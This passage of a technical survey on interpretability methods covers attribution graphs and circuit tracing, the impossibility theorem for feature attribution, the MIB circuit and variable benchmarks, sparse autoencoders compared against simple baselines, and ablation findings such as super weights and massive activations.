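| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After ablation and retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although neither step used balanced data. This is good evidence that the features were useful units to remove, but weaker evidence that people can find a bias nobody suspects, because the researchers had built the dataset around gender.

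### A failed attempt on GPT-2 small

In a post on the forum LessWrong, David tried to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small with the same algorithm. He reasoned that if a circuit explains a prediction, its last feature should make sense and each step back from there should add to the explanation. For five prompts, he took the feature with the largest estimated contribution and looked at which tokens it promoted.

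Only two of the five features matched the model's most likely next token. One promoted a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", where the model's top prediction was "hello", the top feature promoted computer code. Even in the two matching cases, the connections from earlier layers were uninformative, because the strongest came from features with no clear meaning or from a feature for casual exclamations that appeared in both circuits.

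Five prompts are too few to reject the method, and David's set-up was harder than the agreement task. He scored each feature by its contribution to the loss on a single prompt, whereas a matched pair of prompts isolates one difference, such as singular versus plural. He also found that ablating features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the logits. He mainly criticized the connections, which did not show why the model had activated those features. He suspected that SAEs treat each layer too separately and that features spanning several layers would work better.

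### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such features from cross-layer transcoders they trained for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, but only about 88 and 235 features, respectively, were active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary of 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card.

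Replacing the MLPs with the features produces a replacement model. For the research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make the replacement match exactly. They add an error node wherever a reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, and they freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. The outputs then agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

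Freezing makes every direct influence between features linear. If $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from it to a later feature, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the later feature's input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had used the same basic construction with ordinary transcoders. Suppose two earlier features have strengths of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.6 and −0.4. Their edges are 1.2 and −0.4, so the later feature receives 0.8. If its threshold is 0.5, it is active. Within the frozen model these numbers are exact, unlike the estimates of attribution patching, and any error comes from the difference between the frozen model and the real one.

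Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the edges along each path from the node to the output and add up the products. If 60% of the input to the logit comes from feature B, and half of B's input comes from feature A, this path gives A an influence of 0.3. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Researchers still have to group similar features by hand before they can read the graph.

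### Intervening on the features

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its account of the original model is a hypothesis. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested such hypotheses on Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general. Suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". The researchers chose the groups and labels before measuring any of these effects.

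Setting a feature to zero, as in an ordinary ablation, often changed the output too little, so the researchers usually reversed its sign or went further. They suspect zeroing was too weak because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The larger changes may have put the model in an unusual state, and the results were not always as neat as in the Dallas example. On "36+59=", suppressing features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

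Some of the agreement was also nearly guaranteed by the experiment's design. To avoid counting a feature's effect several times, the researchers fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers at their altered values and let the model respond only after that range. They also freeze the attention weights. A direct edge between two features is then nearly certain to pass the test, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. A stronger test is whether the effects continue as predicted through further features to the output, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

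In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and measured how much the strengths of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. The graph is therefore a good guide to which features will respond, but the correlation does not measure whether they become stronger or weaker.

A harder test compared how the original model and the replacement responded to the same change. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a short path in an attribution graph deserves more trust than a long one, unless interventions have confirmed the long path's later steps.

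The 20-prompt check also shows that ablating every active feature on a single prompt is feasible. Building a full graph takes roughly one backward pass per active feature, so it lacks attribution patching's large reduction in passes compared with ablating each feature once. The graph's advantage is that it separates a feature's direct influence from its influence through other features, which an ordinary ablation combines.

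### Prompts without a useful graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is their own judgement of a method they built, and they note that the success rate is hard to measure precisely.

Frozen attention is one cause of failure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Path patching had already found this kind of mechanism in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

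A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War caused the same problem. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that were active on the correct option, and interventions showed that they were a crucial part of the mechanism the graph had left out.

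Error nodes can also hide the computation. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. Explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing prompts about a known person and an invented one.

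### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

An independent team can best check circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism is already partly understood. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the model's computation on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had identified MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

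The graph identified relevant features, including some that respond to the larger numbers in a series and others to whether a number is odd or even. But their effects on the output differed from those of the known neurons. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted late years, especially those above 60, almost regardless of when the war began, so it would support "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only for starting years from 06 to 14, so the dictionary may divide one general comparison into many narrow ones.

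This supports the claim that circuit tracing finds features relevant to a task, but does not confirm that the features divide the computation the way the model does. Goodfire chose the clearest examples by hand from up to 160 candidates, all selected with one prompt. The comparison with the known neurons also used each feature's direct contribution to the logits, which ignores its effects through other components.

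Other researchers can now repeat such work more easily. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organizations including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published joint replications and extensions. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library for finding feature circuits. According to its page on the Python software site PyPI, users can also set features to any value and observe the output, so the same package provides both the graph and a way to check it.

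### Features that switch on and off

Attribution graphs also assume that the set of active features stays the same. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores. If $k$ is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, the first two are active. If an intervention then lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's strength falls from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9, but a standard graph predicts only that the second will fall by 0.2, which misses about 97% of the total change.

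Li set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of SAEs, each pair covering one layer and the next. In 74% to 89% of cases, this changed which features the next layer selected. When the selection changed, the newly selected and dropped features accounted for most of the total change. To account for these changes, Li's margin graph keeps the predicted score of every feature, active or not, and reapplies the TopK rule. On a pair from Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

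The size of the problem depends on the SAE and the intervention. With ReLU SAEs, whose features switch on gradually, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The error was also small when Li reduced a feature by a tenth instead of removing it. When Li removed all 16 active features in the Pythia-70M pair at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard one (0.670 against 0.631). The features in Anthropic's transcoders have thresholds, so they also jump when they switch on, but Li did not measure that type.

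The margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the output worse. Li inserted the predicted features into the model on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the real one. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph, while predicting no change gave 0.237. The margin graph did worse because the test held the SAE's error term fixed. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the model's real activation does. In the real model, a change in the error term cancels the excess, but in the test the excess remained. The test covered one task and one pair of SAEs, but it shows that a feature can switch on or off without a matching change in the model's behaviour.

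Li also timed the alternative of making the change and recomputing the next layer. For 48 interventions at one position on an A100, recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3. The graph reuses its derivatives, so its speed relative to recomputation should improve as the number of interventions grows. On an Apple M4 it was faster from 192 interventions, but on the A100 it was still slower at 768, the largest number tested. Recomputing a single layer takes much less time than rerunning a whole model, so these times do not apply to long paths. Li recommends recomputation for measuring the effect of one feature on the next layer, where it is exact as well as faster at these numbers of interventions.

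## Which methods best predict the effect of a change

An attribution score is useful if it lets a researcher predict the effect of a change. A mathematical result from 2022 suggests that some of the most popular scores can't do this, yet benchmarks from 2025 rank closely related scores near the top. These findings are compatible because they concern different changes.

### An impossibility theorem

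Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about a model's behaviour close to a particular input. Someone who has been refused a loan, for example, may want to know whether a slightly higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, or minus its average output if the baseline is a whole dataset.
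- A method is linear if it treats separate parts of a model separately. When the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input feature, each feature's score must be the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. To see the problem, take a model with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$, which rises steadily to 1. The second rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls back to 1:

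$$g(x) = 3x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A single query at $x = 1.1$ distinguishes them, since $f(1.1) = 1.1$ and $g(1.1) = 0.9$. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ also distinguishes them, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

The proof generalises this construction. Choose any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any score. Away from the input, each function can bend up or down until its average over the baseline produces the chosen score. The two models then have the same score and opposite local behaviour. Suppose a user who sees this score answers "falling" with probability $p$. She is right about the falling model with probability $p$ and about the rising one with probability $1 - p$, so the two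 probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the score and flipped a coin. In the terms Bilodeau and colleagues use,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the user's success rates on the two kinds of model, each measured on the model that is hardest for her.

The proof assumes that the input feature can vary within a neighbourhood of its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. This holds for ordinary ReLU networks but not for linear models, for which the scores do give the right answer.

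### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns worst-case functions, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over a simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report a 25% to 50% chance that the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope.

This range depends on the baseline. If $n = 2$ and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. With a single baseline value of 0.775, whose square is also about 0.6, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

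The experiments with trained networks are better evidence about practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (such as credit applications) and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one input feature at a time over a range around its actual value to measure the true local behaviour. They then tried to predict from the attribution scores whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

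SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because each "feature" was a single pixel, and few people would use an attribution map to predict the effect of one pixel.

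### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raising an input feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01, and the output can't change faster than the feature does. Five evenly spaced queries are enough, because if the output moves by 0.01 anywhere in that range, it must differ from its starting value at one of the five points.

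The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of this size with a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which researchers seldom know for a large network. They also have to decide which features may change, by how much, and how large a change in the output counts, because "Is this feature important?" is too vague to answer with queries.

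Integrated gradients can still predict the effect of some changes despite the theorem. In the example with $f$ and $g$, setting $x$ to 0 lowers both outputs by 1, as the score predicts. The score is correct for this full step to the baseline, though it is uninformative about a small step away from the input. Activation patching also makes a full step, from one prompt's activation to another's. But when several components interact, the individual scores can be wrong, so experiments are needed to find out how well they work.

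### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to run such experiments on a common set of models and tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are the "Mary" and "John" sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

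In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections or components of a model. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and replaces everything else with its activations on an altered prompt. For each circuit $C$ it calculates

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If the logit difference is 3 for the whole model, −3 with everything replaced and 1.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is $4.5/6 = 0.75$.

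Researchers had used "faithful" both for circuits that perform a task well and for circuits that behave like the model, so Mueller and colleagues split the measure in two. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, where 0 is best. A faithfulness of 2 means that, by this measure, the circuit favours the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

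The table gives the CMD for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues could run every kind of method. EAP stands for edge attribution patching, the gradient estimate of each connection's effect.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
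| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP with integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Exact patching was narrowly the best on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it did much worse than the two versions of EAP and the learned mask. The CPR scores in the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* follow a similar pattern. Exact patching scored higher than EAP with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85) but lower on both Qwen tasks (1.21 against 1.63, and 0.85 against 1.16). Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The area under the curve for identifying the circuit's connections was 0.28 for exact patching, 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.81 for the best version of EAP.

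Integrated gradients surprisingly scored better than exact patching, which it approximates. One reason is that exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. But even with unlimited compute, exact patching would measure the effect of replacing one connection while all the others stay intact, whereas the benchmark replaces most of them together. Integrated gradients takes its slopes at points where the whole input has moved part of the way to the altered prompt, so the other connections have already changed too. This may bring it closer to what the benchmark tests, although nobody has shown that it explains the scores.

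Some of the benchmark's other comparisons also favour one side. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it estimated the effect of patching from the altered prompt, and 0.29 when it estimated the effect of mean ablation. The first version had an advantage because the final test also patches from the altered prompt. Methods that rank whole components also did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes their circuits look large. The fairest comparisons are between methods that rank the same units and use the same replacement and number of examples.

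### Combining the methods

In the 2025 competition, three teams tried to improve on these results. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP, and also trained a mask that started from gradient scores. The average of all four sets of scores had a CPR of 2.43 for names on GPT-2 small, higher than exact patching, and 1.88 on Qwen. Another team recalculated each connection's score on many resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. Its circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but on the colour questions in Llama their score was much worse than the ordinary gradient method's (0.45 against 0.14).

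The third team intervened on entire paths from input to output. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, its method did very well on the names task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but scored 0.57 in Qwen. Exact patching of connections had failed on Qwen in much the same way, so success on GPT-2 small is weak evidence of how an intervention method will do on another model.

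### Learning which components to keep

A learned mask gives every component or connection a gate between 0 and 1, which gradient descent adjusts. When the gate is at 1, the component works normally. At 0 it takes its value from the altered prompt, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. A penalty pushes as many gates as possible towards 0.

The usual masks are hard to train. The penalty's strength determines the size of the circuit, so a researcher has to tune it and train another mask for each size she wants. A method from September 2026 avoids the penalty. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score $s_i$ per component and use the same scores for circuits of every size. Each training step works as follows:

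1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep, and a pair of prompts.
2. Set each gate to $\sigma(s_i + c)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $c$ is the number that makes the gates add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with these gates and measure how well it still gives the original answer.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores.

For four components with scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, a budget of $k = 2$ gives gates of 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. A budget of 1 gives about 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. Reducing the budget shrinks the gates but keeps their order, so each small circuit fits inside the larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

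Arora and colleagues prove that, after the first training step with ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted form of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a small error. Later steps differ because the scores already learned determine which components are partly replaced when the model computes the next gradient. The method therefore gets its information from interventions but uses gradients to update the scores.

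Arora and colleagues compared the methods on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task, this time ranking whole attention heads and MLP layers. They measured CPR and "compactness", a score based on how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the alternative, with more weight given to small circuits. The table shows averages on the validation data.

| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes per task |
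|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 backward |
| Learned mask with a sparsity penalty | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 backward |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 backward |
| Exact patching, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 backward |
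| Exact patching, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 | 63,000–144,000 forward |

Matryoshka attribution was the best on both measures. Turning off only the learning of its scores lowered its CPR to 1.33, about the level of integrated gradients. Exact patching again did worse than integrated gradients, despite using many more passes. Denoising was barely better than a random ranking, which scores about 0.25 because every ranking ends with the whole model. Restoring a single component can do little to bring back the answer when the rest of the model is working from the altered prompt.

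AttnLRP and RelP both modify the backward pass, but only RelP treats the attention weights as constants. RelP may therefore miss some heads' influence on where other heads attend, which would be consistent with the gap between 1.32 and 0.72. AttnLRP matched integrated gradients on CPR with a tenth of the backward passes, so gradient methods that use little compute can be competitive if their rules suit the architecture.

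### A high score for a different goal

Arora and colleagues report that their method leads MIB's public leaderboard for circuits made of connections, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. On the validation data, their method scored 6.59, a learned mask with a penalty scored 2.53, and EAP with integrated gradients scored 1.56.

A CPR of 6.59 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than six times as strongly as the whole model does. Their average distance from a faithfulness of 1 is therefore at least 5.59, so their CMD would be far worse than that of a random ranking. The method has found connections that would strengthen the model's preference for the right answer if the rest were replaced. This is useful for some purposes, but it doesn't describe well how the intact model reaches its answer.

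The results also differ on compactness, which tests whether a small circuit still prefers the right answer. Averaged over the 12 combinations, compactness was 0.93 for EAP with integrated gradients and 0.83 for the default version of Matryoshka attribution. A Matryoshka variant that used plain gradient descent and trained more often on small circuits reached 0.94, so EAP with integrated gradients is about as good as the learned method on this test.

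Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR can grow without limit and that large circuits dominate it, so they introduced compactness. A user can also choose another training objective, such as matching the model's own logit difference. CPR compares methods fairly only if they are all designed for strong performance on the task. Integrated gradients is not, since it attributes the logit difference without searching for the set of connections that increases it most.

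Arora and colleagues also point out that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, because its scores are neither complete nor linear. The scores can't be complete because adding the same number to all of them leaves the gates unchanged. They see the method as an example of the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues called for, in which the researcher states the task and optimises for it. Exemption from the theorem removes one obstacle to accurate prediction but does not guarantee it. The benchmark results support the method only for the kind of change on which it was trained and tested, which is replacing the values of many components at once with their values on a matched prompt.

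### A benchmark for variables

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A researcher who thinks Llama does the same picks features of an activation that she claims hold the carried digit. To test this, she runs the model on "17+25" but sets those features to the values they take on "30+47", where nothing is carried. If she is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such interventions that produce the predicted answer.

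Mueller and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the activation into units. Distributed alignment search learns directions from the hypothesis. For the other three, they trained a mask to select the best units from a fixed set of SAE features, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or individual numbers in the activation (called neurons in the benchmark). The table shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the science questions, the variables are the position of the correct choice and the letter the model should output.

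| Units | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 88 (94) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 82 (99) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 78 (98) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 70 (89) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) |

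SAE features were 9 to 14 points worse than neurons on average in all five columns. The table omits the carried digit in Gemma-2, where the two were almost level, at 32 and 33. This comparison is close to like for like, because the same procedure, trained on the same examples, selected the units in both cases. Distributed alignment search had an advantage over all three because it could fit its directions to the hypothesis.

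This result complicates the case for learned units more than the earlier comparison of neuron circuits did. An SAE is supposed to separate quantities that neurons mix, but here it made them harder to isolate. A single public SAE for each layer may lack a feature for the position of an answer. Supervised methods are still improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the only team to enter this track of the competition made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

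### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One of the simplest methods was among the best at detection. It takes the difference between the average activation on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it, and uses that as the concept's direction. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features.

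In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs. The team was trying to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations, worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team therefore gave SAE research lower priority, but did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

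These comparisons are fair for choosing the best tool for a task. They are less fair as tests of what an SAE learns, because the simple direction and the linear probe both had labelled examples of the concept, while the SAE was trained without labels. The detection tests also don't measure the effect of a change, since nobody altered the model.

Researchers who work on SAEs replied on both points. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) blamed the usual way of choosing features. They argued that the features active on texts about a concept are usually not the ones that affect what the model writes. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. The SAE supplied the candidate features, but choosing among them required knowing each one's effect on the output.

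Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results for concepts that a researcher can already name, but argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs remain useful for finding concepts she can't. MIB's variable track, AxBench and the test with harmful requests all start from a named concept, so none of them measures how well SAEs find unknown ones.

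## What removing or repeating parts of a network has shown

Perturbing a network directly, like training a sparse autoencoder, can reveal something that nobody has named in advance. Researchers have removed, exchanged or repeated parts of a network without knowing what to expect, and some of these simple changes had large and surprising effects. Such a result counts against gradients or learned decompositions only if someone had applied them to the same question and got a wrong answer, and often nobody had tried them.

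### Deleting neurons that prefer one class

It is tempting to assume that a neuron that responds mainly to cats must be important for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on image classifiers. They scored each neuron's selectivity by

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

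where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that responds to every class equally scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then deleted neurons and measured the fall in accuracy. Deleting selective neurons did no more harm than deleting others.

This result depends partly on the metric. If deleting a neuron affects only one of 1,000 equally common classes, getting every example of that class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much deleting it affected overall accuracy. But deleting a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped predict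 how much a unit mattered to a given class.

The method that failed here was judging a neuron by the inputs that activate it, not gradients or decomposition. Estimating the effect of each deletion with gradients, as Mozer and Smolensky did in 1988, would have addressed the same question as the deletions. The finding is still relevant to SAE features, because researchers also name them after the texts that activate them. It is also consistent with the gap that Arad and colleagues found between a feature's activity and its effect on the output.

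### A single weight that a model cannot lose

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one weight out of about 7 billion in Llama-7B. The model could no longer write sensible text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose roughly a thousandfold, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, did far less damage.

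A first-order gradient estimate would probably rank this "super weight" low. After training, the slope of the average loss is near zero for every weight, so the ranking depends on the small slopes that remain. Suppose the super weight is 2 and its slope is 0.000001, while an ordinary weight is 0.02 and its slope is 0.001. The estimate is value times slope, which gives 0.000002 for the super weight and 0.00002 for the ordinary weight, ten times as much. Optimal Brain Damage used curvature instead, but curvature also describes the loss only near the weight's current value, and deleting a super weight is a very large change.

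This failure of gradients is predicted, not recorded, since Yu and colleagues found the weight by another method. The prediction applies only to the average loss, not to a metric such as the logit difference.

Deletion alone would not have found the weight either, because testing every weight in the model would take about 7 billion forward passes per prompt. Yu and colleagues instead looked for extreme values among the inputs and outputs of the last weight matrix in each MLP. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output gives its row. This search takes one forward pass and no gradient. They then deleted the candidate weight to see how much the model depended on it.

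### Massive activations

Yu and colleagues traced part of the damage to one very large activation, which the super weight produces and which remains in the residual stream through the later layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had described such activations earlier that year. A handful of activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They occur in a few fixed places in the residual stream and at only a few tokens, often including the first one in the text.

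Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B collapsed when they set these activations to zero, but that its performance hardly changed when they set them to their average values. The model therefore needs the large values but does not use them to carry information about the particular text. Wang and colleagues had preferred mean ablation because of constants like this. A researcher who tried only zero ablation could easily conclude that these activations hold something essential about the prompt, while one who tried only mean ablation would think they did nothing.

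Normalization shows how a gradient could miss the collapse. Suppose the stream at one token consists of only two numbers, 1,000 and 1, and the next layer divides both by the length of the vector. It receives about 1 and 0.001. If a researcher sets the large number to zero, the layer receives 0 and 1, so the small number now has a thousand times its usual influence. The gradient gives no warning of this, because changing 1,000 slightly makes almost no difference after the division:

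| Number after normalization | Actual change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The large one | −1 | −0.000001 |
| The small one | +0.999 | +0.001 |

A real stream has thousands of numbers, so the effect is less extreme, but it is the same kind of saturation as in attention heads with one dominant score.

The same gradient would accurately estimate the effect of mean ablation, where both the change and its effect are small. Activation patching between two ordinary prompts would also show almost no effect, because the massive activations are nearly the same in both. Patching and its gradient estimate would therefore equally fail to detect these activations, because of the replacement value rather than the use of derivatives.

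Later work suggests that language models can do without such large constants. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with an extra gate on the output of each attention head. The gate reduced the massive activations, and the models performed slightly better.

### Deleting and swapping layers

A researcher can delete a whole layer by leaving out what it adds to the residual stream. Several groups did this in 2024, and *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) summarises two of the results. Men and colleagues selected the layers whose output was most similar to their input, and removed up to 25% of the layers from some models with surprisingly little loss. Gromov and colleagues found that later layers often contribute less to the output than earlier ones. However, the next layer may compensate for a deleted one, as Patrawala and colleagues found,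 so a small loss does not prove that the deleted layer did nothing.

Deleting a layer shows whether a model can do without it. To test whether the order of layers matters, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also swapped adjacent layers. Swapping should reduce accuracy if the second layer depends on the first layer's output, but not if the two layers' contributions are independent, because their sum is the same in either order. Across the models they tested, deleting or swapping layers preserved 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and the earliest layers were the most sensitive.

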